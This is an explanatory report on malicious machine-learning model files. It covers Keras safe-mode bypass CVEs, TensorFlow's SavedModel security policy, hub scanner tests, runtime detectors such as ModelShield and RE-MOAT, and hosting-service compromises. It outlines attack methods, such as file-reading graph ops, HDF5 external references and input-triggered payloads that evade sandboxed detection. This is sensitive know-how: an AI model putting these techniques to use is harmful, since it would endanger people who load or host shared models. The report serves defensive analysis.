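The same `.h5` model with a malicious Lambda layer could do the same damage in Keras 2.12 and Keras 3.10. For Keras 2.12, Google's position was that the documentation covered the risk and there was no vulnerability. For Keras 3.10, Google's name is on a CVE with a severity of 7.3. The difference is that Keras 3.10 had a safe mode setting that was supposed to prevent the damage, which gave users a specific reason to expect protection.

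The refusals are less arbitrary than they look, because they depend on what the developers have led people to expect. TensorFlow's developers promise nothing about malicious models, but the Keras developers promised that one kind of model wouldn't load. Google's team was trying to withdraw that promise by saying that safe mode isn't a security boundary, but it said so in private messages that became public through a research paper. The users who needed to know were reading the documentation, where the setting was still called safe. The survey by Digregorio and colleagues suggests that the name reassures people.

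The Keras team hasn't strictly followed its own written policy either. Under Joyce's addition, the topics it covers, including running other people's models, don't count as vulnerabilities in Keras. If that wording still applied in 2025, the team could have cited it to reject all four reports, but it fixed the reported problems instead.

It did the same for a fifth flaw that summer. The security company HiddenLayer reported that a layer for using PyTorch models inside Keras could run an attacker's code despite safe mode. According to HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2025), the company sent its report on 30 July, and the developers published a fix on 13 August and agreed to a CVE on 25 August. They then stopped replying about a joint announcement, and HiddenLayer published the details on 17 October.

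### The cases of 2026

Neither Google nor the Keras team appears to have said publicly in 2026 whether safe mode counts as a security boundary. Reports have continued, and GitLab's *Advisories for Pypi/Keras package* lists one advisory for 2024, seven for 2025 and 11 for 2026, excluding duplicates.

One 2026 case involves TensorFlow's own model format, SavedModel. Keras's TFSMLayer lets a Keras model include a SavedModel. In Keras 3.13.0, a `.keras` file could use this layer to load an attacker's SavedModel even with safe mode on. The attacker's code would then run when the user asked for a prediction, according to *CVE-2026-1462* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute. The flaw has a severity score of 8.8. The person who found it received $900 from huntr, which offers no money for TensorFlow reports.

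TensorFlow's developers reject reports about harmful SavedModels because they regard a SavedModel as a program. In Keras, this makes the flaw serious, because safe mode is meant to refuse programs and so should refuse to load a stranger's SavedModel. Google used TensorFlow's warning in 2024 to argue that there was no vulnerability, but here the flaw is a vulnerability for the very reason given in that warning.

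Two more flaws from the summer arise when safe mode has not been set. A program can rebuild a single layer from its configuration without using the normal function for loading models, which leaves safe mode neither on nor off. In Keras 3.14.0, the check for Lambda layers treated this as if the user had deliberately turned safe mode off, and allowed the embedded code. Red Hat's *Bug 2496942 (CVE-2026-12481)* (2026) recorded the flaw on 3 July, and PyPA's *PYSEC-2026-3631* (2026) gives it a severity of 8.8. GitHub's *GHSA-v2w2-w228-c444* (2026) describes a similar mistake in the layer for PyTorch models, with a severity of 7.8. These flaws mainly threaten developers who write their own tools for handling Keras models, because the normal loading function has safe mode on by default.

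Other advisories concern dangers that safe mode was never designed to stop. Safe mode controls which Python objects Keras rebuilds, but not how Keras reads the weights. The weights in a `.keras` file are in HDF5 format, which allows a file to refer to data stored in another file. An attacker could make the weights refer to a file on the user's machine, and Keras would read its contents into the model. To learn those contents, the attacker would need to see the model's predictions or obtain a newly saved copy. GitLab lists three advisories for variants of this problem, one of which describes an incomplete fix for an earlier one.

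A weights file can also declare a much larger array than it contains. In GitLab's example, a `.keras` file of 100 to 400 KB declares an array of 50,000,000 by 50,000,000 numbers. At four bytes per number, that would need 10 petabytes of memory, so the program runs out of memory and stops. TensorFlow's developers say they don't treat a model that exhausts resources as a vulnerability, but two Keras advisories cover this kind of harm.

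Comparing the two projects by counting recent advisories would therefore be misleading. Keras has 11 for 2026 and TensorFlow has almost none, yet a stranger's SavedModel can still run harmful ops as soon as TensorFlow loads it. Keras has more advisories partly because it has a protection that researchers can break.

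## What model hubs and hosting services have to do themselves

People usually download a stranger's SavedModel from a hub, and they may then run it on a hosting company's servers. TensorFlow's developers promise no protection at either point, so the hub is responsible for any checks before download, and whoever operates the machine must provide any isolation for the running model.

In its notice about Lambda layers, CERT/CC advised hubs to distribute models in the latest safe formats where possible, scan uploads for features that can run code, and refuse or flag models that have them. This advice suits Keras better than TensorFlow. A hub can ask for a `.keras` file instead of an `.h5` file, but SavedModel has no safer version, and its risky feature is the graph itself.

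### What the hubs check

Digregorio and colleagues compared the official documentation of five hubs in 2025. Only Hugging Face described any scanning of uploads:

| Hub | What it distributes | Protection documented in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | More than 2.1 million models in many formats | A virus scan, a pickle scan, a search for leaked passwords, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog |
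| Kaggle Models | Models in many formats, including those from TensorFlow Hub | No scanning; Kaggle isolates the notebooks that run on its own servers |
| TensorFlow Hub | SavedModels, through Kaggle Models since 2023 | None |
| Keras Hub | `.keras` models | None |
| PyTorch Hub | Models in GitHub repositories, along with the Python code that loads them | None |

Kaggle could be scanning uploads without saying so, but users can't rely on a check that nobody has described. Kaggle's isolated notebooks protect people who try out a model there, but not people who download it to a laptop. This matters for TensorFlow in particular because its official collection of SavedModels is now on Kaggle.

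Much of Hugging Face's scanning targets pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects. Many PyTorch models use it, and a pickle file can run Python code as soon as a program loads it. The scanner lists the Python modules that a file would import and marks suspicious ones. It can't check a SavedModel's graph, which isn't a pickle. In October 2025, Hugging Face also announced the addition of VirusTotal, a service that checks files with many antivirus programs (Digregorio et al., 2026).

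Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warned Google, Microsoft and Hugging Face that attackers could exploit systems that fetch models by name alone. A name on a hub leads to whatever its current owner publishes, so the same line of code might download a harmless model in March and a malicious one in June. Even a perfect scan of the first model would not detect the second. A company can reduce this risk by recording the exact version it checked and refusing any other.

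### A test of Hugging Face's scanners

Digregorio's team also tested Hugging Face's scanners, using the flaws it had found in Keras and in Skops, a library for saving models from the machine-learning toolkit scikit-learn. Skops comes from Hugging Face, which promotes it as a secure way to share models.

With Hugging Face's permission, the team uploaded seven malicious files, each of which opened a command shell, and four harmless Keras models. The researchers didn't disguise the attacks, and they waited until several weeks after the flaws became public. The virus scanner reported no problem with any of the files, and the pickle scanner called every one "not a pickle". The other two scanners did better:

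| Uploaded file | Malicious? | Protect AI | JFrog | Hugging Face's final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A `.keras` model that names a dangerous Python function | Yes | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| A `.keras` model that turns off safe mode | Yes | Suspicious | No result | None |
| An `.h5` model with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No result | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A `.keras` model with a malicious Lambda layer | Yes | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
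| Two Skops models | Yes | No issue | "Not a model" | Safe |
| A pickle file with a `.skops` name | Yes | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer | No | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Keras models without a Lambda layer | No | No issue | No issue | Safe |

Hugging Face shows the most severe result from any scanner. This worked well for the first file, which only Protect AI caught, and for the malicious Lambda layers, which only JFrog caught.

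The pickle scanner missed the disguised pickle because it relied on the file's name. When the researchers uploaded the same file with a `.pkl` or `.h5` extension, the scanner flagged it as a malicious pickle.

The most worrying result is that Hugging Face labelled the two Skops models "Safe" although no scanner had properly examined them. Neither Protect AI nor JFrog supported the format. A label such as "not checked" would have been accurate and given users a reason to be careful.

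Flagging the harmless Lambda layers is less clearly a mistake. Keras's safe mode blocks them too, so a hub could reasonably warn about them. But JFrog wrongly reported that they contained malicious code. If a hub gives the same label to a function that does nothing and one that opens a shell, users may learn to ignore the label.

Labels influence people. In the team's survey, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable if a model came from a hub with built-in scanners, such as Hugging Face.

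### Attacks made from TensorFlow's ordinary functions

None of the files in that test was a SavedModel. Researchers had been publishing attacks on that format since at least 2023, when HiddenLayer's *Machine Learning Models are Code* described several models that misused TensorFlow's file functions. One returned the contents of a secret file instead of a prediction, and others wrote files of the attacker's choice. HiddenLayer also built an image model that leaked a file bit by bit when given particular pictures.

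HiddenLayer reported this to Google, which decided the issue was not severe enough to track as a security bug. Google recommended running untrusted models in a sandbox and invited HiddenLayer to publish the problem as an ordinary issue on GitHub. The reply was consistent with TensorFlow's policy, and it meant that hubs couldn't expect a fix from TensorFlow.

A scanner can catch the simplest attacks of this kind by searching the graph for the names of standard TensorFlow ops that read and write files. Palo Alto Networks' *Understanding Model Threats* describes a rule that does this, separate from the company's rule for ops outside the standard set. The company also notes that such an attack needn't make the model's predictions worse, so users may never notice it.

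The attacks in *My model is malware to you* avoid functions with obviously suspicious names. The paper found 1,083 functions in TensorFlow 2.15.0 that remain in a model after saving, and used large language models to work out what each could do besides its stated purpose. It then used 20 of these functions to build four complete attacks: one stole a file, one revealed the victim's IP address, one ran the attacker's code, and one gave the attacker remote access to the machine.

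Hugging Face, TensorFlow Hub and ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, detected none of them. TensorFlow Hub probably didn't scan models, since it documented no scanning. Hugging Face and ModelScan were looking for malicious models, so their failures are more informative.

Nabeel and Starov's *Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* explains why scanners miss these attacks. A typical scanner compares the names in a graph with a list of suspicious functions but has no information about what the other functions can do. The paper proposes a second check, in which a language model examines graphs that pass the ordinary scan.

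Their two example attacks are weaker evidence than the four in *My model is malware to you*. Both call Python from inside the graph, which HiddenLayer says works only within the program that created the model, so they might fail as written on a victim's computer. Two other research teams later ran all four of the earlier attacks and recorded their effects on the system.

The researchers behind those four attacks reported them to Google, Hugging Face and ModelScan, and wrote in 2025 that they were working with all three on the problem. Tests in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) suggest that scanners had improved only superficially a year later. ModelScan now flagged two of the four attacks, and another free scanner, ModelAudit, flagged all four. But both gave the same warnings for harmless models that contained the same ops. ModelAudit was reacting to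 ops ordinarily used to save and restore checkpoints. A hub that acted on these warnings would also have to reject harmless models.

### Detecting attacks by running the model

Two detectors from 2026 test the policy's statement that there are no good ways to detect malicious models. Both run a model and record its system calls, so they can catch file theft no matter which op carries it out.

RE-MOAT, by Digregorio and colleagues, compares a model's behaviour with a list of what harmless models do:

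1. The researchers ran 600 harmless models that they had generated themselves, including 100 SavedModels, and about 1,000 more from Hugging Face.
2. They recorded each kind of interaction with the operating system, such as reading a particular file. An analyst checked that an attacker couldn't abuse it, then added it to the list for that framework and stage.
3. To test a new model, RE-MOAT starts recording just before the framework loads or runs it, and reports anything that isn't on the list.

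Ali and Case's detector, ModelShield, takes the opposite approach and looks for 195 patterns of harmful behaviour. In one pattern, the model opens a file containing a private key, reads it, connects to an outside address and sends data. ModelShield can compare the amount of data sent with the amount read, which helps it ignore unrelated events. It also tracks which system calls come from the model, even if the model starts other processes.

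Both teams tested their detectors on nearly the same collection of pickle-based models from earlier research. The collection's original labels give these results:

| Detector | Method | Malicious models caught | Harmless models flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Inspects the file | 75 of 84 | 16 of 252 |
| ModelAudit | Inspects the file | 82 of 84 | 91 of 252 |
| ModelShield | Runs the model | 47 of 84 | 0 of 252 |
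| RE-MOAT | Runs the model | 59 of 80 | 0 of 254 |

The low catch rates look worse than they are. Of ModelShield's 37 misses, 23 ran without doing anything that Ali and Case considered malicious, and 16 of those only printed a message. Four more failed because of errors or missing files, and one was a harmless model with the wrong label. Excluding these 28, 56 of the tested models could have done harm. ModelShield caught 52 of them once Ali and Case had installed some missing software, and the four it still missed worked only on Windows.

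RE-MOAT's developers also considered all 21 of the models it missed harmless, and most of those models only printed a message. ModelShield let four models pass that write a harmless test file, such as `p0wn3d.txt`, while RE-MOAT's results imply that it flagged such models. Flagging them may suit a hub better, because an image classifier has no reason to write such a file.

The lack of false alarms matters even more on a hub, where nearly all models are harmless. Ali and Case ran the file-inspecting scanners on 10,000 models from their larger collection. Together, the scanners flagged 565, but only eight of these were malicious. A person checking the warnings would have had to examine about 70 models for each real attack. ModelShield found five of the eight. Two of the others crashed before their malicious code ran, and the third read a sensitive file but did nothing further with it.

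For TensorFlow, the evidence is promising but limited. Both detectors caught all four attacks from *My model is malware to you*, but RE-MOAT's largest test, on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, covered only the loading stage of PyTorch and Keras models. Ali and Case scanned 145,000 models, of which only about 1,160 (0.8%) were for TensorFlow or Keras. Neither team published a separate false-alarm rate for SavedModels. RE-MOAT also has no list of normal behaviour for loading a SavedModel, so it could miss an attack that a graph carries out during initialisation.

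An attacker can avoid both detectors by making the model attack only when it receives a particular input. ModelShield tests an image model with a random picture. If a malicious graph acts only when four particular colour values in the picture match a secret code, and each value can range from 0 to 255, a random picture has about a one in 4.3 billion (256⁴) chance of setting off the attack. HiddenLayer's image model already used particular pictures as triggers in 2023. Digregorio's team knew of no real malicious model designed to evade this kind of analysis, but attackers have had little reason to try while hubs rely on inspecting files.

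ModelShield could also miss the HiddenLayer model. Many of ModelShield's patterns require a harmful step after the model reads a file, such as sending data over the network, and a model that returns the stolen data in its predictions doesn't need that step.

Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle for a hub. ModelShield took a median of 12.3 seconds per model, and one copy can process about 4,856 models a day. At that rate, one copy would need more than 14 months to check 2.1 million models, but 100 copies would need less than five days. The hub would have to carefully isolate the machines that run ModelShield, because it would be running every malicious upload itself.

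The statement in TensorFlow's policy is therefore too pessimistic about detecting simple attacks. A hub that runs each upload could probably catch most models that do harm immediately, with few false alarms. But the developers are right that nobody can rely on a clean result, because a model that behaves well during a test of a few seconds may behave differently when a customer uses it.

### Malicious models in real use

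Counts of scanner warnings may overstate how common malicious models are, because scanners produce many false alarms. By April 2025, Protect AI had reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models on Hugging Face. Digregorio and colleagues cite this figure as evidence of the threat, but a large share of the issues may be harmless.

Confirmed malicious models are much rarer. An earlier study, MalHug, identified 91 among more than 705,000 models on Hugging Face, according to Ali and Case. RE-MOAT found 23 in its large test. ModelShield found 41 among 105,000 models uploaded to Hugging Face between 25 March and 5 May 2026, but none among 30,000 on the Chinese hub ModelScope or 10,000 on Kaggle.

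Most of ModelShield's 41 finds appear to be researchers' experiments. About three quarters have "bypass" or "poc", for "proof of concept", in their names. Ali and Case classify only two as real malware:

- One claimed to be a version of the language model Qwen2, which should have needed about 300 MB, but its model file was only 10.2 KB. When someone loaded it, it gave a remote attacker a command line on the machine. People or automated systems had downloaded it 108 times in three days.
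- The other posed as a small add-on for an existing model. It collected information about the machine, including a list of its user accounts, and sent it to outside servers. Nobody had downloaded it.

Hugging Face's scanners had missed the first model, and the hub removed it within two days of receiving Ali and Case's report. The scanners had flagged the second, but it was still available in September 2026, as were the five other models among the 41 that the scanners had fully flagged. Hugging Face evidently doesn't remove a model just because a scanner has flagged it, so users still have to read the scanners' warnings, and 34 of the 41 models had no warning.

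Ali and Case continued scanning until 19 August and found another 105 malicious models, two of which they again considered real malware. One had already been downloaded 126 times when ModelShield detected it, within an hour of its upload.

None of these studies reports a malicious SavedModel in real use. ModelShield's first 41 finds were all in pickle or in formats that can contain or load Python objects, such as PyTorch's and NumPy's. Ali and Case don't give the formats of the later 105 in their paper. HiddenLayer found an early suspicious Keras file on VirusTotal, dating from Christmas Day 2022. It only printed "INFECTED", so its maker was probably testing antivirus programs.

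This is only moderate evidence that attackers rarely use SavedModels, because the large scans included few or none of them and the usual scanners wouldn't have recognised a well-hidden attack. But attackers do have good reasons to prefer pickle. It runs their Python code directly, while an attack in a TensorFlow graph has to write a file or exploit a bug, and Hugging Face has far more PyTorch models for a malicious one to imitate.

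### Services that run customers' models

A hub that stores uploaded models puts the people who download them at risk. If it also runs them, it puts its own systems and its other customers at risk. An attacker then doesn't have to persuade anyone to download the model, because the service will run it on request.

A model has the same permissions as the TensorFlow process, which on a cloud service may cover more than local files. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* points out that a job running a customer's code often has an identity that can also control the platform, for example by starting other jobs or deploying models. Customers may also share GPU machines, request queues, and the registry that stores container images. Each of these can let one customer reach another, even if the container around the model works as intended.

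In April 2024, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz showed that a malicious model could compromise Hugging Face's inference service, which returns predictions from hosted models. They uploaded a PyTorch model containing malicious pickle code and ran it through the service, which gave them control of the model's container. From there, they could reach the internal address that supplies cloud machines with credentials and take on the identity of the machine running the container. This could have exposed other customers' models and data.

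The service had no barrier between the model and those credentials. The Wiz team also found that it could write to a container registry shared by several customers, so an attacker might have been able to replace another customer's software. Hugging Face said it had fixed the problems.

In November 2024, researchers at Palo Alto Networks described a related weakness in Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for machine learning. If a company deployed a malicious model from a public hub, the model could obtain permissions it didn't need for making predictions and copy the company's other models in the same project, including ones trained on private data. The attack did not cross from one customer to another. Google has since fixed the weakness.

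A malicious SavedModel that ran code by writing a file or exploiting a kernel bug would be in the same position as the PyTorch model, so a host that accepts SavedModels needs the same barriers. In particular, the model should have no access to the machine's credentials, no permission to write to shared registries, and no identity that can manage other jobs.

The host may not notice if one of these barriers fails. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* notes that loading a model, requesting a prediction and running a training job are normal events on such a platform. The audit log may show only that a job ran, even if the job changed the machine's network rules and fetched another customer's software. To detect this, the host must also record what happens inside the job, for example by monitoring its system calls and network connections while it serves real customers.

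## Arguments for and against leaving the risk with users

TensorFlow's policy makes users responsible for isolating untrusted models, whether the user is a hosting company that can pay engineers to do it or a student with a laptop who usually can't. Other projects also leave this responsibility with users. *Spark ML Model Security*, from the data-processing framework Apache Spark, states that responsibility for security "ultimately lies with the end user or deploying organization". Spark's developers expect users to check where a model came from, verify that nobody has altered it, and assess its risks as they would for any other outside software.

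Whether this is fair depends mainly on what a framework could do instead, and on whether users know that they have the job.

### The case for the policy

Harmless models need file ops too, so anyone inspecting a graph has to know which path each op will receive. The graph may compute that path only while it runs, for example by assembling it from pieces of the input.

No general method can predict what a graph with loops and branches will do. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever finish. A similar proof shows that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it will ever reach a particular instruction, such as one that writes a file. An inspection tool could reject every graph it couldn't verify as safe, but it would then reject many harmless models too.

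The best place to stop an attack is the environment a model runs in, which the user controls. Only the user knows whether a machine holds patient records or nothing of value, and whether a model came from a colleague or an anonymous account. According to PyTorch's *Security Policy*, the trustworthiness of a model "is not binary", and users should match their caution to the model, its use and the risk they can tolerate.

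A plain warning can also be better than a protection that doesn't work. Users may isolate a SavedModel or decide not to run it if they believe it is a program, but they have less reason to do either if they believe the framework will stop an attack. The history of Keras supports this argument, since researchers repeatedly bypassed a setting called "safe mode".

However, promising protection is useful even when the protection fails, because its developers are then expected to fix it. The Keras developers repaired safe mode each time it failed, but no one is obliged to make a similar repair for the user of a malicious SavedModel. The argument for a plain warning is therefore strong if a protection would fail faster than its developers could fix it, and much weaker if it would stop most attacks most of the time.

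### Do people expect a program?

TensorFlow's developers want to be held no more responsible for a malicious model than Python's developers are for a malicious script that deletes files. But unlike someone who runs a script, someone who loads an image classifier may not know that they are running a program, because they only wanted something to label pictures.

In the blog post *On malicious models*, the security researcher 5stars217 (2023) agreed with TensorFlow's developers that models are programs by design and that this isn't a vulnerability. But 5stars217 also noted that attacks through models surprise some people, who think of a model as a pure function, which turns an input into an output and does nothing else. CERT/CC made the same observation when it wrote about the implicit policy that users assume.

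People do blame the developers of some interpreters for what scripts do. Browser makers, for example, treat it as a serious vulnerability if a web page's JavaScript can read the user's private files. People expect this protection because browsers exist to open strangers' pages, while Python is mainly used to run programs that the user has written or chosen to install.

Some TensorFlow users, such as companies that train and serve their own models, use it much as a programmer uses Python. Others run models made by strangers. The project made this easy by creating TensorFlow Hub, which Digregorio and colleagues describe as a collection of models from Google and community contributors, with simple functions for importing them. This weakens the project's argument that users should have known the risk.

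Developers can misread even explicit wording, as they have with `trust_remote_code`. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 600 developer discussions and found that some people also confused `trust_remote_code` with the setting that selects a model's version. The two researchers who sorted the discussions agreed only moderately on the categories. Still, if developers can misread a setting with "remote code" in its name, they are unlikely to guess that a function called `load` can be dangerous.

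### A survey of people who load models

Digregorio and colleagues tested how much such settings affect people's confidence. Sixty-two people completed their survey, and the researchers analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models. Of these, 33 worked mainly in machine learning or AI, nine in cybersecurity, and 11 in related fields such as data science.

The respondents saw four short Python scripts that load a shared model. They rated their comfort with each from 1 to 10 and gave reasons for any discomfort. Two used Keras, one with safe mode off and one with it on. The other two used PyTorch, one with and one without its "weights only" setting, which is meant to load a model's numbers and block its code.

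| Script | Average comfort, out of 10 | Respondents worried about code execution |
|---|---|---|
| Keras, safe mode off | 4.5 | 44 of 53 |
| Keras, safe mode on | 7.8 | 8 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only off | 5.9 | 28 of 53 |
| PyTorch, weights-only on | 7.0 | 13 of 53 |

If safe mode had made no difference to people's comfort, a result as strong as the one for Keras would occur by chance about three times in a billion. For PyTorch, the figure is about five in a thousand.

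Both scripts with the protection off let a model run any Python code, but far more people worried about the Keras one. This is probably largely because of the settings' names, since `safe_mode=False` sounds risky while `weights_only=False` looks like a technical detail.

With safe mode on, eight people still worried about code execution, and four of them were cybersecurity specialists. Forty of the 44 people from other fields and five of the nine specialists were not worried, although the same researchers had found three ways to execute code despite safe mode. Some of the extra confidence was justified, since safe mode does block ordinary Lambda code in a `.keras` file, but the drop from 44 worried people to eight was much larger than the protection justified.

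Hubs with built-in scanners similarly reassured 39 of the 53.

The researchers recruited a small sample through social media and direct contacts, so the percentages may be quite different among model users in general. They didn't tell respondents that the survey was about security, but the list of reasons for discomfort included cybersecurity, which may have reminded some people of it. The survey also didn't test SavedModel. TensorFlow's ordinary SavedModel loading function has no safety setting, so users don't get even the hint that `safe_mode=False` provides.

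Defenders of TensorFlow's policy can point out that a reassuring name made people much less careful. Critics can reply that people respond to words in the line of code they are about to run, so TensorFlow should put its warning there.

### Unread warnings, missing alerts and repeated work

Critics object that a warning in a repository file doesn't reach most users. There seems to be no figure for how many TensorFlow users have read SECURITY.md, but security researchers are more likely than other people to open it, because projects usually use a file with that name to explain how to report a bug. Some of the people at risk may not even know that they use TensorFlow, for example, if they add classifiers from the internet to a photo-sorting program that runs on it.

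TensorFlow's developers could answer that their warning is for the programmer who built the photo sorter. This is reasonable, because the programmer decided to accept strangers' models and could have isolated them. But the customer's safety then depends on the programmer reading, understanding and acting on the warning.

Another problem is that patching tools don't report flaws that have no CVE. That is why CERT/CC published a CVE for Keras over Google's objection.

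A CVE would achieve little for a graph that misuses a documented op. TensorFlow's developers have no corrected version to offer, so every installation would show an alert that no update could remove, and administrators would learn to ignore it. The criticism is much stronger for a memory bug in a kernel, because developers can fix the bug and an alert would prompt people to install the corrected version.

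Critics also call the policy wasteful because thousands of users must each build a protection that the framework's developers could build once. If 5,000 teams each spend one day on a sandbox, they use more working time than ten engineers do in two years. Many of those sandboxes will also have mistakes that a specialist would have avoided. The platforms that distribute models don't solve the problem either. Siddiq and colleagues examined five of them and found that none fully sandboxes a model's custom code when someone loads it. They want platforms to enforce security boundaries instead of relying on passive warnings.

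The best answer to this complaint is that a single sandbox wouldn't suit everyone. TensorFlow runs on phones, laptops and large clusters, with and without GPUs, and some users need access to files and networks. If its developers imposed a sandbox, they would probably get the complaints that hosting platforms already get when their restrictions stop a model from working.

This is a good reason not to force a strict sandbox on everyone, but it doesn't rule out a safer default that people with unusual needs can turn off. Several other projects have chosen defaults like this.

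### What PyTorch, llama.cpp and ONNX chose

PyTorch's developers write in their policy, in almost the same words as TensorFlow's, that "running untrusted models is equivalent to running untrusted code", and they also recommend a sandbox. But they rank the ways of loading a model. They consider safetensors, a format for weights alone, the safest and most restricted. They call the weights-only setting "secure to our knowledge", but concede that it exposes more to attack than safetensors does. They say that nobody should ever load an untrusted checkpoint with the setting off.

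PyTorch then made the safer choice the default. In *BC-Breaking Change*, mikaylagawarecki announced that `torch.load` would use weights-only loading from version 2.6, after warnings that had begun in version 2.4, and PyTorch confirmed the change when it released version 2.6. PyTorch files use pickle, but the weights-only reader does not import anything and calls only a short list of functions and classes needed to rebuild arrays of numbers. As a reason for the change, the announcement cited a real attack in which an intern at the Chinese company ByteDance put malicious code into checkpoints to attack the training of models on a large cluster.

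PyTorch's new default broke some existing work. Users who had saved a whole model as a Python object could no longer load it without turning the protection off. Users may have to approve particular classes before loading other files, such as those with NumPy arrays. Someone in a hurry may instead set `weights_only=False`, which PyTorch's developers say nobody should do with an untrusted file.

The protection has also failed. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025) describes a flaw that let a malicious file run commands despite weights-only loading in every version up to 2.5.1. Version 2.6.0, which made weights-only loading the default, also fixed the flaw. According to the original report, included in OSV's *PyTorch* entry, people used the setting because PyTorch's documentation presented it as safe. After the default changed, Ubuntu's *CVE-2026-24747* (2026) recorded another flaw, through which a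 malicious checkpoint could corrupt memory and perhaps run code. Version 2.10.0 fixed that one.

These failures resemble those of Keras's safe mode, and they show that a safer default doesn't replace a sandbox. But PyTorch's users got a fix and a CVE each time, even though an attacker needed a malicious file. TensorFlow's developers would normally reject a report about a malicious SavedModel for that reason alone.

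TensorFlow's developers couldn't simply copy PyTorch's weights-only default. PyTorch can leave out a model's code because many users already have it from another source. A SavedModel is meant to be complete, and without its graph it is only a checkpoint. Weights-only sharing would still work for many common models. If a stranger retrained MobileNet to recognise birds, for example, the user could build MobileNet from Keras's code and load only the stranger's weights. Weights-only sharing would not work for a stranger's new architecture, because the user would have to get the code from the stranger too.

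The developers of llama.cpp, a program for running language models, avoid most of the problem by using the GGUF file format. Google recommends GGUF to model makers because it holds weights and descriptive information but no executable code. The code that performs the calculations is part of llama.cpp itself, so an attacker who makes a malicious file has no file-writing op to misuse and normally needs a bug. However, llama.cpp can't run a new architecture until someone adds support for it.

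The llama.cpp project also narrowed its definition of a vulnerability in January 2026, but in a different way from TensorFlow. The table compares the text of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* from just before the change with the text of llama.cpp's *Security Policy* from March:

| Subject | January 2026 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted models | Always use a sandbox | Always use a sandbox |
| Parts of the project covered | No list | The core code, the code for GGUF files and most of the server |
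| Flaws that only make the server unavailable | No general exclusion | Not covered |
| Evidence | No explicit demand for a demonstration | A working demonstration |
| Reports written with AI | Allowed, if the reporter says so and checks them | Not accepted if AI wrote the whole report |

The list in the March text includes the directory with the code that reads GGUF files, and it doesn't require the file to be benign. The policy is somewhat ambiguous, because the developers also say that the topics in their advice to users, which include untrusted models, don't count as vulnerabilities. In practice, the project has fixed such bugs as vulnerabilities. OSV's *CVE-2025-53630* (2025) describes one, with a severity score of 8.9, in which a number in a GGUF file could grow too large and make the program read or write outside its own memory.

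That fix missed some cases. According to Intruder, which tracks CVEs, an attacker could still use a file to write at least 528 bytes of their own data past the end of the reserved memory. The project fixed this in build 8146, after the March text was added, so the narrower policy did not prevent the fix.

Accepting such reports creates work that a small project may not be able to finish. The volunteers who maintain llama.cpp ask for at least 90 days to fix a flaw. *Breaking Local AI Runtimes*, by the security company Cyera, reports that five of ten llama.cpp CVEs were still unpatched on 1 June 2026, including two in the server with a severity of 9.2. Cyera published its own patches for the five. Users at least knew about these flaws, but the delay supports the view that maintainers shouldn't promise more than they can deliver. TensorFlow's maintainers now have a similar problem, since Google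 has mostly limited work on the framework to fixes.

ONNX is the closest of the three to SavedModel because it also stores a graph, though the graph is limited to predefined operators. Digregorio and colleagues report that scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the "most secure solution" for storing scikit-learn models. But the available converter can't translate many of these models. A converted model also loses its original Python object, and it suits prediction much better than further training. If someone extends ONNX with operators from an outside library, the user has to trust that library too.

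| Project and format | What a file can do by design | Main cost in flexibility |
|---|---|---|
| TensorFlow, SavedModel | Use any op in the user's installation, including those for files and networks | Little, because one file can hold almost any model |
| PyTorch, weights-only loading | Supply numbers and a few permitted kinds of object | The user needs the model's code from somewhere else |
| llama.cpp, GGUF | Supply weights and descriptive information | Developers have to add each new architecture to the program |
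| ONNX | Combine operators from a limited set | Some models don't convert, and training is harder |

In each case, the developers made files safer by limiting what they can express. TensorFlow's developers kept a format that can hold nearly everything, which is useful to a company that moves its own models from training to a server. Restrictions on strangers' models would not help that company, but they would take very little away from a person who only downloads classifiers.

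### Options between a warning and a sandbox

TensorFlow could require the user's consent before a graph uses files or the network. The loader would list the graph's ops, including those inside branches and loops, and compare them with a table of what each op can access. MobileNet would load without a prompt. A text model could read the vocabulary in its own `assets` directory, but any other file or network op would cause the loader to stop with an error until the user gave permission.

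The table would be hard to get right because it would have to cover the hidden capabilities behind the attacks in *My model is malware to you* as well as obvious ops such as `WriteFile`. TensorFlow's developers know their own code better than outsiders do, and they would only have to make the table once for each version. But any op they overlooked would let an attack through without a question.

The user would also need enough information to answer a permission prompt. One of the attacks in *My model is malware to you* adds the attacker's key to the file that controls who can log in to the machine remotely. If the prompt mentioned only writing files, the user might assume that the model was saving its progress. Showing the file's path would be far more useful, but the path may not be available until the graph runs. By then the model may be on a server with nobody there to answer.

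Consent can also fail when users are shown misleading information, as happened with Skops, a library for sharing scikit-learn models. Skops lists the types in a file that it doesn't trust and refuses to load the file until the user approves them. Digregorio and colleagues made a malicious file for which the list showed only `builtins.int`, Python's harmless integer type, so even a careful user would have approved it. Skops checked the type's name but used a different part of the file to decide what to run. Its developers have fixed this flaw.

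People may also stop reading permission requests if they see too many. Siddiq and colleagues found that only 2 to 4% of the models on three large platforms, including Hugging Face, need custom code, so most users of these platforms would rarely have to give permission. However, that is still about 45,000 repositories, including well-known models such as DeepSeek-R1, and a person who wants one of these models has a strong reason to agree. Nobody appears to have published a similar figure for SavedModels that need files outside their own directory.

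PyTorch now uses a narrower form of consent. PyTorch Hub runs Python code from other people's repositories, and it used to show only a warning first. From PyTorch 2.11, it asks for confirmation by default if a repository is not on a trusted list. A programmer can skip the question by declaring in the script that the repository is trusted. TensorFlow's developers could do the same in the library that loads models from TensorFlow Hub, with Google's own models on the trusted list. This would not affect companies that load their own models from disk.

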